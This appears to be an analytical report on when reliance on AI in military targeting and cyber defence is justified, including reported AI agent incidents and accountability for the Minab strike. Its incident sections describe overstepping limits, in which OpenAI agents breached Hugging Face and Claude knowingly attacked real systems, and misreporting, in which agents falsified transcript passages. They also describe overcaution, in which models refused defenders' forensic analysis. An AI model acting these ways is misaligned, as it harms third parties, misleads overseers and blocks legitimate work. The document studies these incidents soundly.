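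OpenAI has changed what it expects when staff are unsure whether an alert is real. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes when a monitor finds concerning behaviour. If a severe alert pages the responsible teams and they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a better rule when pausing does little harm, but teams will keep following it only if severe alerts are uncommon, because a team that has to stop work several times a day for false alarms will soon find reasons to call alerts false.

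OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the developers tested the monitoring on an incident whose outcome they already knew. The number of false alerts it raises in an ordinary week would be just as informative.

METR's investigation is a useful check on OpenAI's account of how the agents behaved, but not on its account of how the company responded. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigation did not cover the company's detection and repairs. Nearly everything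 the public knows about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI.

METR also found that agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. An investigator of AI agents therefore first has to establish that the record is genuine, whereas Admiral Fogarty's team could rely on the Aegis tapes because the Vincennes crew had not altered them. Establishing this is much easier if the company keeps a copy where the agents cannot reach it.

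### What Hugging Face saw

AI also helped the victim, Hugging Face, detect the attack. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it used a language model that sorts security signals from everyday noise. But it detected the attack more slowly than it should have. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of a later Hugging Face report, several layers of the company's defences produced signals, but the severity of the alerts did not rise as it should have. The intruders moved through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

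Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack, says in a post for the training institute SANS that the early probes each looked too minor to escalate. This is the base-rate problem again. Lowering the threshold enough to catch every minor probe would have given Hugging Face's analysts many more false alarms to read. Lee recommends decoys, such as fake accounts and passwords that no employee has any reason to use. These raise the base rate because most people who touch them are intruders. If five intruders and one confused employee touch a decoy in a month, five of the six alarms are real, compared with one in a hundred from the ordinary detector.

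Leading commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safety rules could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model, which it ran on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Refusing such requests from the public may be sensible, but Hugging Face learned during an emergency that the refusals also hinder defenders. Lee advises organisations to test a substitute model before an attack.

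### Anthropic and its contractor

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. All six runs involved test environments from Irregular, a contractor that builds and helps to run such evaluations.

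Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one test, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website. When Claude could not easily reach the invented target, it attacked the real company instead and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

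Anthropic says these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. This is clearly right about the internet connection, which either company could have found by trying to open a public web page from inside the test before starting. Anthropic acknowledges that both could have checked the access and the logs more carefully. It does not say what each company believed the other had agreed to do, and preventing such a misunderstanding is an integrator's job.

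But the models' behaviour also affected the outcome. In all four runs against the company with the matching name, the older model, Opus 4.7, eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real but continued anyway. A newer research model stopped in a similar situation, though only after it had compromised a real company's application. Anthropic rightly warns against inferring a trend from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

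Nobody noticed the problem earlier because it appeared in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. An employee who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Anthropic found them within a day of starting its review because it knew what to look for. Network logs would have been a better place to look from the start, since any internet connection from a supposedly sealed machine is a fault, whatever the model was trying to do.

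### From event to notice

The time between an intrusion and its discovery was much longer at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrusion began** | 11 July | April, for the earliest |
| **Company linked it to its models** | 20 July | 24 July |
| **Company told the victims** | 20 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach |
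| **Company told the public** | 21 July | 30 July |

Hugging Face detected its intruder, while the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Without Anthropic's review, they might never have learned that someone had been in their systems. Once Anthropic knew, it took three days to notify them and three more to inform the public.

OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face for three days, yet on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It discovered its own involvement three days later, after its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and the two companies compared findings. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had by then notified law enforcement of the attack, and says the case will probably raise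 questions about liability and disclosure standards.

Both companies chose what to publish and when. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, so defenders could probably learn from cases beyond the published ones.

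### How this differs from targeting

Cyber defenders usually learn of a mistake sooner than a targeting staff does. A wrongly blocked employee phones to complain within minutes. Defenders can also replay old logs through a new detector and count what it misses. But quick feedback comes mainly from false alarms. The organisations that Claude entered gave no feedback for up to three months because they did not know about the intrusions.

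Most mistakes in cyber defence can also be reversed, unlike a strike on an occupied school. An administrator can reconnect a machine or restore an account, and CrowdStrike's customers eventually got their computers back. Recovery can still take a lot of work. Lee writes that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because its staff could not distinguish harmless test code from real malicious software. Some losses are permanent, however. An organisation cannot undo the theft of its data, and a hospital that postpones treatment during an outage may permanently harm patients.

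Cyber defence is more exposed than military targeting to failures in shared software. A targeting error usually affects one site, while a single faulty CrowdStrike file stopped millions of computers around the world within hours. Armed forces become more exposed to this kind of failure as more of their commands adopt one platform. If a bad update made Maven misread a common type of building, every staff that installed it could make the same mistake that week. The military could release updates to one command first, as CrowdStrike now does with its customers. But a misread building wouldn't crash the computer, so somebody at that command would have to check the targets against independent sources before the update went any further.

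## When reliance on military and security AI is justified

An officer who uses targeting software relies on a model, the system around it and the institution that runs both. The model is reliable if its outputs are usually right in the conditions where she uses it. The system is reliable if the resulting strikes usually hit valid targets, which also depends on the databases, the reviewers and how much time the reviewers have. Trusting the institution means expecting it to look for errors, admit them and stop using the software when it should.

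Good evidence about one of these can be poor evidence about the others. A program that always retrieves the right file is reliable, but the system will still fail if the file is ten years out of date. A staff's low error rate last year means little if its commander has since dismissed the people who checked for errors.

### Trust that follows the test results

The simplest account of justified confidence is that trust should match measured reliability. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) applies this to combat systems. Browne and Bailey want testers to measure how often a system fails, in many conditions and with its human operators. Commanders would then decide whether that rate is tolerable for the job. An error rate of 5% might be acceptable in a program that makes recommendations but not in one that controls a weapon.

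A model that makes no mistakes in 100 tests could still have a true error rate of almost 3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 tests without a mistake. The result holds only for conditions like those in the tests, so a force that might fight in desert, forest and snow would need about 300 tests for each. Developers can run this many tests on software that recognises vehicles, because they can use thousands of recorded images.

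### Plans and forecasts

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) of the US Army War College accepts this approach for recognising vehicles, because an operator can in principle check the answer and developers can retrain a model that got it wrong. He objects to extending it to planning and to predicting what an enemy will do. A failed plan may still have been the best one available, and a successful one may have rested on a coincidence in the data. He borrows John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which don't.

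He would instead ask whether the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures fits its surroundings. Suppose a staff is planning a river crossing. Representational fit is good if the software clearly shows the bridges, the enemy units and the gaps in its own coverage. Inferential fit is good if the explanation for an enemy withdrawal is plausible and doesn't rest on a chance pattern. Adaptive fit is good if the staff revises that explanation when the enemy comes back. The staff would judge all three after each round of decisions and watch for decline.

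This is a sensible list of things to watch, but Pfaff gives no scale or minimum score, so two officers could disagree about whether a system fits and have no way to settle it. A commander could also conclude that a system fits because the operation went well, an inference Pfaff distrusts. He compares a fighting force to a predator that need not catch everything it chases. The comparison suits missed opportunities better than wrong strikes, which can kill bystanders.

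Forecasts are also easier to test than he suggests. If a program gives a 70% chance of an attack on 100 occasions, attacks should follow on about 70 of them, which staff can check by counting. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) use a coin to show the limits of such knowledge. Enough flips will establish that the chance of heads is 50%, but not how the next one will land. The researchers would prefer software to report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs, rather than a 90% chance of an uprising. Users who see the first wording are also more likely to ask how many cases there were. For uprisings, there are hundreds at most.

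Pfaff's objection is therefore strongest for rare events and for plans a staff will use only once. It is not a reason to relax the standard for identifying targets, because the question of whether a building is a school has a right answer.

### Handlers and dogs

People also come to trust a system by working with it for a long time. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers should see themselves as handlers of AI systems, like handlers of military dogs, rather than as users of a tool. A dog is opaque and sometimes disobeys, but a handler who has trained with it learns what it can do and senses when it may misbehave. Training also shapes how an animal does a job. A hunting retriever told to fetch will bolt over any obstacle, while a guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe.

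Wood also separates performance trust (that a system is capable and reliable) from moral trust (that it is ethical and sincere), following Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. Software that hits enemy vehicles every time but takes no account of nearby civilians would deserve only performance trust. A system that holds back near civilians will strike less reliably but may be the better one to use. Testers who report a single reliability score would hide this difference.

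The analogy is weakest on feedback, because a handler sees his dog bite the wrong person, but an officer may never learn that she approved the wrong building as a target. Months of use can therefore make her more comfortable with the system without improving her judgment. Wood concedes in a footnote that pet owners are not always the best at predicting what their animals will do, however much they trust them. A contractor can also replace a model overnight, which doesn't happen with a dog, and an officer's feel for the old version may mislead her about the new one. Wood's idea seems most useful for training, where a soldier can practise for months on one system and find out each time whether it was right.

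### How a better model can lead to more wrong strikes

All three accounts are partly about people, and a hypothetical calculation shows why people matter. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. Reviewers catch 90% of the wrong ones, so 2 get through. The contractor then delivers a model that is wrong only 1% of the time. The commander is impressed and gives the reviewers less time for each target. They now catch only half of the errors, so 5 of the 10 wrong targets get through, up from 2.

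The number of wrong strikes is the number of targets, times the model's error rate, times the share of errors that reviewers miss:

| | Targets | Model's error rate | Share of errors missed | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model, careful review** | 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 2 |
| **Better model, careful review** | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 1 |
| **Better model, hurried review** | 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 5 |
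| **Better model, hurried review, twice the targets** | 2,000 | 1% | 50% | 10 |

The better model reduces wrong strikes only if reviewers catch more than 80% of its errors. If they keep catching only half, the model's error rate would have to fall to 0.4%, a fifth of the original rate, to bring wrong strikes back down to 2.

A commander who knows only the model's error rate cannot tell which row applies to his unit. His staff could plant targets they know to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers caught 45 of 50, their true catch rate would probably be between 78% and 97%, which is precise enough to distinguish careful from hurried review. Some of the planted errors should be impossible to detect from the target file alone, because two people who read the same faulty record can both miss the same mistake.

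### When human approval is a real safeguard

Requiring a person's approval prevents errors only if that person can find them and act on them. She needs time to check, information that the software did not use, and the authority to refuse without damaging her career. It also helps if waiting is safe. The American officers who checked the false nuclear warnings of 1979 and 1980 had most of these advantages. Skill matters too, as the West Point results suggest, but only if the error is visible.

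Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that last-minute human approval is the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm in combat. In his example, intelligence has linked a white van to a threat, and a soldier who sees one has little to go on except how it moves, the time of day and what is normal in the area. If those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, he argues, a model could use them too. If they are not, the soldier is guessing under stress. A tired soldier would probably also struggle with a situation too new for a model with extensive training data.

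Any rule for firing at vans will miss some attackers or kill some innocent drivers. Santoro wants the armed forces to decide how to balance those errors when they design the system. Operators would watch for signs that the system as a whole had gone wrong, such as an odd pattern of engagements, rather than second-guess each decision.

He is right that policy should set the balance, so that no soldier has to invent it in seconds. But he assumes that the operator knows no more than the system does, and approval is useful mainly when the operator does know more. A soldier may be able to radio the checkpoint that searched the van ten minutes ago, and an analyst can look up a building on a public map. Watching for patterns also does little about isolated errors, such as one school among 1,000 targets.

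Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the Army War College, expect human approval to fail because reviewers will be overloaded. They compare reviewers to Lucy in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who can't keep up with wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt. She hides the unwrapped ones, and the supervisor, who sees none, orders the belt to go faster. Hill and Gerras predict that overloaded officers will approve recommendations in batches, accept them without proper scrutiny, or change the settings without permission so that the software decides more cases alone, though a person would still officially control every strike. They think that weapons that decide for themselves are probably inevitable, and that an AI designed to weigh the risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a person advised by AI.

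Their prediction fits the officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names, but it holds only if nobody can slow the pace of decisions. In missile defence the enemy sets that pace, and a crew with one minute to decide may add little. The commander of a planned air campaign mostly controls the pace and could give reviewers more time. Even a weak check can be much better than none. In the hypothetical, the hurried reviewers still stopped 5 of the 10 errors. Removing the reviewers would make sense only if the delay they caused did more harm than the 5 mistaken strikes would have done, or if they could spend their time on a better check.

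Probasco and colleagues describe people as the last line of defence for keeping these systems within international humanitarian law. An army that agrees should want to know how often those people miss the system's errors, which is another reason to plant errors and count how many they catch.

### Remedies and the failures they address

Researchers have proposed many remedies for such failures but tested few of them. The evidence for most of these remedies comes from accidents and older automation, not from trials with current AI.

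| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits on scope** | Staff use a tool for tasks or places that nobody tested | No known trial |
| **Tests in realistic conditions** | A model does well in the laboratory and badly in the field | Tests exposed a Patriot fault before 2003, but nobody corrected it |
| **Readiness assessment** | Officials approve a system after a technical demonstration alone | No known comparison of systems with and without it |
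| **Operator training** | Operators follow wrong advice or miss what the software does not flag | In flight simulators, it reduced only the errors of following wrong advice |
| **Dated and linked source data** | Staff act on old records | No known trial in targeting |
| **Independent vetting** | Reviewers repeat an error in a shared file | Calls to radar stations exposed false nuclear warnings |
| **Power to slow down** | Reviewers have too little time | OpenAI adopted a pause rule in 2026, without published results so far |

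Limits on scope are easiest to enforce when a tool does one thing. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that works out what a sniper could see from a given point. They worry more about language models that companies present as an all-purpose "battle buddy", which can identify units, suggest plans and send commands to a drone. An officer who gets good answers to some questions will be tempted to ask others that the model was never tested on. Even a narrow tool can be used where it doesn't work well. A model that learned to spot flooded buildings in Houston, for example, may do badly in Germany. Probasco and colleagues therefore advise commanders to set conditions for using each system and revise them as the situation changes, as they already do with rules of engagement.

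Readiness assessment is meant to catch systems that are technically mature but not fit to use. The Pentagon rates technologies from 1 (someone has observed the basic principles) to 9 (proven in operation). Browne and Bailey point out that a model could reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would add five tests:

- Alignment: does the system pursue the commander's goals within his limits, such as no-strike zones?
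- Justified confidence: do trials, including deliberate attempts to break it, show how often it fails?
- Governance: does somebody monitor it in use, control new versions and have a way to switch it off?
- Data readiness: do the training and test data cover the conditions of use?
- Human readiness: do operators know when to accept its advice and when to doubt it?

In an emergency, a commander could field a system that fell short on one of these, but the shortfall would be on record. Browne and Bailey admit that nobody can say exactly how much alignment is enough, and that governance can turn into box-ticking. Their idea of data readiness also has a gap, because it mostly covers the data developers use to train and test a model. At Minab, the bad information was reportedly in a database that staff consulted during operations. A targeting program could meet the data standard and still retrieve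 a false description of a school from such a database.

Probasco and colleagues recommend that operators complete classroom study, practice and, where lives are at stake, a formal examination. They also recommend certifying whole units repeatedly, giving each unit an AI safety officer, and sharing some incident reports with developers and the public. Certifying units makes sense because hurried review is a fault of the unit rather than the individual.

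Dated and linked records help with errors that training cannot reveal, such as an old description that looks current. The software could show each record's age on the approval screen and block any target whose record is too old or conflicts with another database. Checking old records takes time. If 300 of 1,000 records were more than a year old and each took two hours to check, 20 analysts would need three ten-hour days. Independent vetting takes even longer, and it was optional for the targets at Minab.

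Both remedies therefore depend on someone being able to slow down. Before a campaign, a commander could cap the number of targets each reviewer may approve in a day and require a senior officer to sign for any increase. This would be the easiest protection against the hurried review in the hypothetical. It would not help a crew under missile attack, because they can't slow down.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

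Armed forces also rely on the companies that supply their models. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over who should decide what a model is reliable enough to do.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that in autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its limits on use with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

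In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that leading AI models are not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer to work together on making them more reliable. He agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He objected to mass surveillance more because of democratic values than because of reliability. He gave no error rates, so readers could not judge from the statement how far the models fell short.

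The Pentagon's case was mainly about control. According to the District Court, Defense Secretary Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and that they would never hold a veto over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly wrote that operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. The Pentagon also worried about reliability, because Claude might refuse an instruction in the middle of an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), officials feared this could cost lives and pointed to a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency, which seems to be a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The District Court noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model,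 and that nothing in the record showed it was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about the two designations. On 27 August the District Court struck one down, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had at first argued that Anthropic could access its models after the military had installed them, but had backed away from this argument. The court found that Anthropic could neither see directly how the Pentagon used Claude nor enforce its usage limits by technical means.

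On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The judges found "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to because, by Steptoe's account, one law requires a bad motive, while the appeals court read the other as requiring only a risk.

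Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The ban on Claude in Pentagon contracts stands for now. By May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight other companies, including Google and xAI, in its classified systems (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*).

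The two sides still describe the limits differently. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits the District Court described. He may have meant different terms, or he may have been describing how the two limits would work in practice.

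Neither ruling depended on whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Testing could answer much of that question. The Pentagon also fears refusals, and its staff could measure how often a model refuses the tasks they expect in an operation and keep a second model ready. They would need to do this for every supplier. According to the District Court, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

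Tests cannot settle whether a military and its AI supplier should trust each other. The Pentagon had to trust Anthropic not to send an update that made Claude less useful in war, and Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to respect limits that the company could neither monitor nor enforce.

### The cost of refusing useful AI

Browne and Bailey warn that operators who trust AI too little may reject a tool that would have saved lives. Amodei accepts a version of this argument, since he calls partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy.

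In the same hypothetical, suppose analysts without software get 3% of 1,000 targets wrong and careful reviewers catch 90% of the errors. That leaves 3 wrong strikes, compared with 2 when the same reviewers check the old model. A commander who rejects that model because it makes mistakes therefore accepts one more wrong strike. But if the software leads him to attack 2,000 targets instead of 1,000, there are 4 wrong strikes, and he has to show that the extra attacks saved more lives than they took. They might, for example by destroying launchers before they fire. Nobody has published figures that would show whether this happened in Iran or Gaza.

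The case for relying on AI is strongest where delay is deadly and people can correct its mistakes quickly. Software that sorts casualties after a bombing may save people whom an overworked medic would have reached too late, and the medic can still change the order. In targeting, software that can only remove targets from the list may be the best place to start, because it could not add a school by mistake, though its errors could still do serious harm.

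## Who answers when the system fails

A military staff with good reasons to rely on its software will still sometimes attack the wrong building. Officers and governments can be held responsible for that in several ways, which require different amounts of proof. A prosecutor must prove far more to imprison an officer than a government must prove to get compensation from another government, and a general can relieve a subordinate of command with less evidence than either.

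### Four kinds of accountability

| | Who answers | What somebody has to show |
|---|---|---|
| **Criminal guilt** | An individual | The person broke a criminal rule with the required state of mind, usually intent and sometimes recklessness |
| **State responsibility** | A government | Its forces or agencies broke an international obligation |
| **Command or administrative discipline** | A member of the armed forces or a government employee | The person failed in a duty that came with the job |
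| **Contractor liability** | A company | A defect or a broken contract caused the harm, and no immunity protects the company |

Criminal guilt is usually the hardest to prove. According to Just Security, an attacker who doesn't do everything feasible to verify a target breaks the law of war but doesn't automatically commit a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor normally has to prove intent and knowledge, so an officer who carelessly trusted an old record would be acquitted.

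Some courts have not required proof that an attack on civilians was deliberate. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites a 2003 judgment of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "willfully". A reckless officer knows of a serious risk that the target is civilian and attacks anyway. The International Committee of the Red Cross also counts recklessness as willful, but scholars disagree about this, and the US military generally reads "willfully" as meaning deliberately. Whether a reckless officer is found guilty could therefore depend on which court hears the case.

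Commanders can also be guilty of crimes that their subordinates commit. Just Security writes that the commander must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The Rome Statute applies that test to civilian superiors, but for military commanders it is enough that they "should have known". In both cases a subordinate must first have committed a crime, so a commander can't be held liable under this rule when everyone below them was merely careless.

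American military law has a lesser offence, dereliction of duty, that requires only negligence. An article in Just Security describes it as the most realistic charge for a case like Minab. The offence applies only to uniformed service members, which excludes civilian intelligence analysts, software engineers and the Secretary of Defense.

A state can be held responsible without anyone identifying the person at fault. It is responsible for everything its armed forces and agencies do in their official roles, and if they broke the law of war, it owes full reparation. But it is hard to find a court that can hear the case. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Iran Air 655, the airliner shot down by the USS Vincennes, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims without admitting liability.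 The aviation treaties Iran invoked don't cover a strike on a school, and the United States has since ended a friendship treaty that gave Iran another basis for bringing a case to the court.

Discipline needs the least proof and has the mildest consequences, such as a reprimand or a lost command. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none. Kumar quotes the military's explanation that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict, but that the label "war crimes" is "typically reserved for intentional acts".

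Contractors are the best protected from liability. The law professor Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that they are indemnified against product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system on the ship that shot the plane down. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both because they arose from combat. The Pentagon could still enforce its contract with a supplier, but it could hold the supplier only to what the contract promised.

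### Many small lapses

Suppose a wrong target has to pass five offices, and each independently catches 80% of such errors. About one wrong target in 3,100 gets past all five. If every office becomes somewhat careless and catches only half, one in 32 gets through, almost a hundred times as many. But each office's lapse makes an error only two and a half times as likely to get past that office, so an investigator who examined any one of them would find a modest decline that a supervisor would normally handle with a reminder.

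Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. A court judges each person by what he did and knew, so it cannot convict an officer by adding four other people's lapses to his. Knowledge can also be scattered. At Minab, an analyst reportedly knew the site had changed, and other people knew it was on the target list, but no published account identifies anyone who knew both. A disciplinary board has similar difficulty assigning blame if each person followed the procedure for his own post.

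State responsibility avoids the problem because the five offices belong to one government. It fits failures of this kind better than any other form of legal responsibility, but it also gives victims the fewest courts in which to bring a claim.

### The responsibility gap

Responsibility can also be hard to assign when a machine learns. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because they can predict and control it. If the machine keeps learning in use, both may be unable to predict what it will do. A responsibility gap arises when the machine causes harm and no one seems to have had enough knowledge and control to be fairly blamed.

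In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that kills soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, and they could not foresee everything it would learn. The commander who sent it did not choose its targets. Nobody can punish the weapon, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believes that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

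The usual argument is that a commander is responsible for choosing to use a weapon he couldn't fully predict, just as an artillery officer is responsible for firing shells without knowing exactly where each will land. This argument is strong when the risk was obvious or nobody had tested the weapon. It is weaker after 10,000 successful uses, when using the weapon may have been a reasonable decision that went badly. The commander's government would still be answerable, since the Pentagon's law of war manual places legal duties on people, not weapons.

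Another reply, from Regan's Lieber Institute article on sociotechnical systems, is to spread accountability among the people who design, test, buy and use a system, instead of looking for one person who controlled all of it. That could recreate the many-hands problem, in which each person's share of the fault is too small to hold anyone responsible. The proposal is stronger if the duties are assigned in advance. If a named officer is responsible for checking the age of every record on a target list, an investigator at least knows whom to ask about an old one.

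The idea of a responsibility gap fits Minab poorly. The published accounts trace the error to an old description of a building, which a person could have read and checked. Catching the error didn't require anyone to predict what a learning machine would do. An officer may not be able to tell why a language model ranked a site third, but she can still find out what the building is if she has time.

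### The nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator is often wrongly blamed, which protects the technology and the company that made it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control.

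Requiring human approval can make someone answerable for decisions she had little chance to check. An officer with 72 seconds per target has the formal authority to refuse each one, but is unlikely to find an error in that time. If a strike kills civilians, the file will include her name on the approval but may not include the people who set her quota.

Military history supports half of Elish's idea. The Vincennes inquiry focused far more on the crew than on the company that built Aegis, but the crew received almost no punishment. That focus still matters because armed forces tend to fix what their investigators examine. After Minab, officials could focus on staff in the same way if they use "overreliance on AI" to mean that some staff were lazy, and never ask who told them what the software checked.

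### Crootof's case against blaming AI

Crootof argued in April 2026 that whether Claude had picked the school, as many people were then asking, was the wrong question. The Pentagon had a deeply flawed process for choosing targets, she argues, and would have kept making such mistakes with or without AI. As examples from before the current systems, she cites the strike on the Kunduz hospital and an August 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In both, operators read ambiguous information as confirmation of what they already believed. The United States called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake".

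She also cites a review of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm in Afghanistan. Acting on such findings, the Pentagon published a plan in 2022 that included using AI to reduce the danger to civilians, and then hired about 166 people to carry it out. Defense Secretary Hegseth later abolished the policies and the posts. The same experts found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This is evidence against the idea that protecting civilians makes a force less effective, though it doesn't prove that protecting them made the missions succeed, because better intelligence would improve both.

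Crootof expects AI to multiply old errors by letting each operator engage more targets, and to add new ones, such as answers that language models make up. She sees this as another reason to redesign the whole process, including which tasks to give to AI. She wants armed forces to learn from other high-risk industries and to restore the work on civilian harm. She also proposes compensating civilians harmed by accidents in war, which would give governments a financial reason to prevent such accidents.

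Most of what officials have since said about Minab supports her argument. The old record, the short deadline and the missing staff were institutional faults, and the overreliance on AI arguably was too. She gets one historical example wrong. A crew member on the Vincennes typed in the label that identified the Iranian airliner as a fighter, but she writes that Aegis mislabelled it and the crew deferred to the system. The correction helps her argument, because it means people have blamed the machine for a human error for almost forty years.

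She may overstate the "legal loophole for accidents". She argues that nobody is criminally liable if nobody acted willfully, and that the state isn't responsible if no internationally wrongful act occurred. But skipping a feasible check breaches the law of war, even if nobody meant any harm. The loophole covers a force that checked properly and was still wrong, but it doesn't free a state from responsibility if its force ignored a warning to check again.

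### The UN mission's finding on Minab

On 17 September 2026, a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission led by three independent jurists reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile that was aimed at the naval base and missed. The mission also found that the school was hit twice, and that the second missile struck the upper floor after children had moved there. It used satellite images, videos and weapons analysis, and interviewed 73 people for the whole report, which also covers Iran's repression of protests.

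The UN mission named the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack. Human Rights Watch (2026) explains that such attacks include those not directed at a specific military objective. The mission relied on recklessness, saying that the United States had attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). It therefore did not need to find that anybody knew the building was a school.

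A defence lawyer could make at least two arguments. The first is that the planners aimed precisely at a building they believed to be military, so the attack was mistaken but still directed at a specific objective. The second is that the mission attributes awareness of the risk to "the US", while a prosecutor would have to find a person who was aware of it. Information held across several offices may be enough to hold a state responsible, even if no one official had all of it. If senior officers bypassed warnings about out-of-date intelligence, as alleged, those general warnings would not show that they knew about the school, but could show that they knew some of their targets might be civilian.

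More than 100 US-based experts in international law had been more cautious in April. According to Kumar, they thought the strike probably broke the law of war and could be a war crime if evidence showed that those responsible were reckless.

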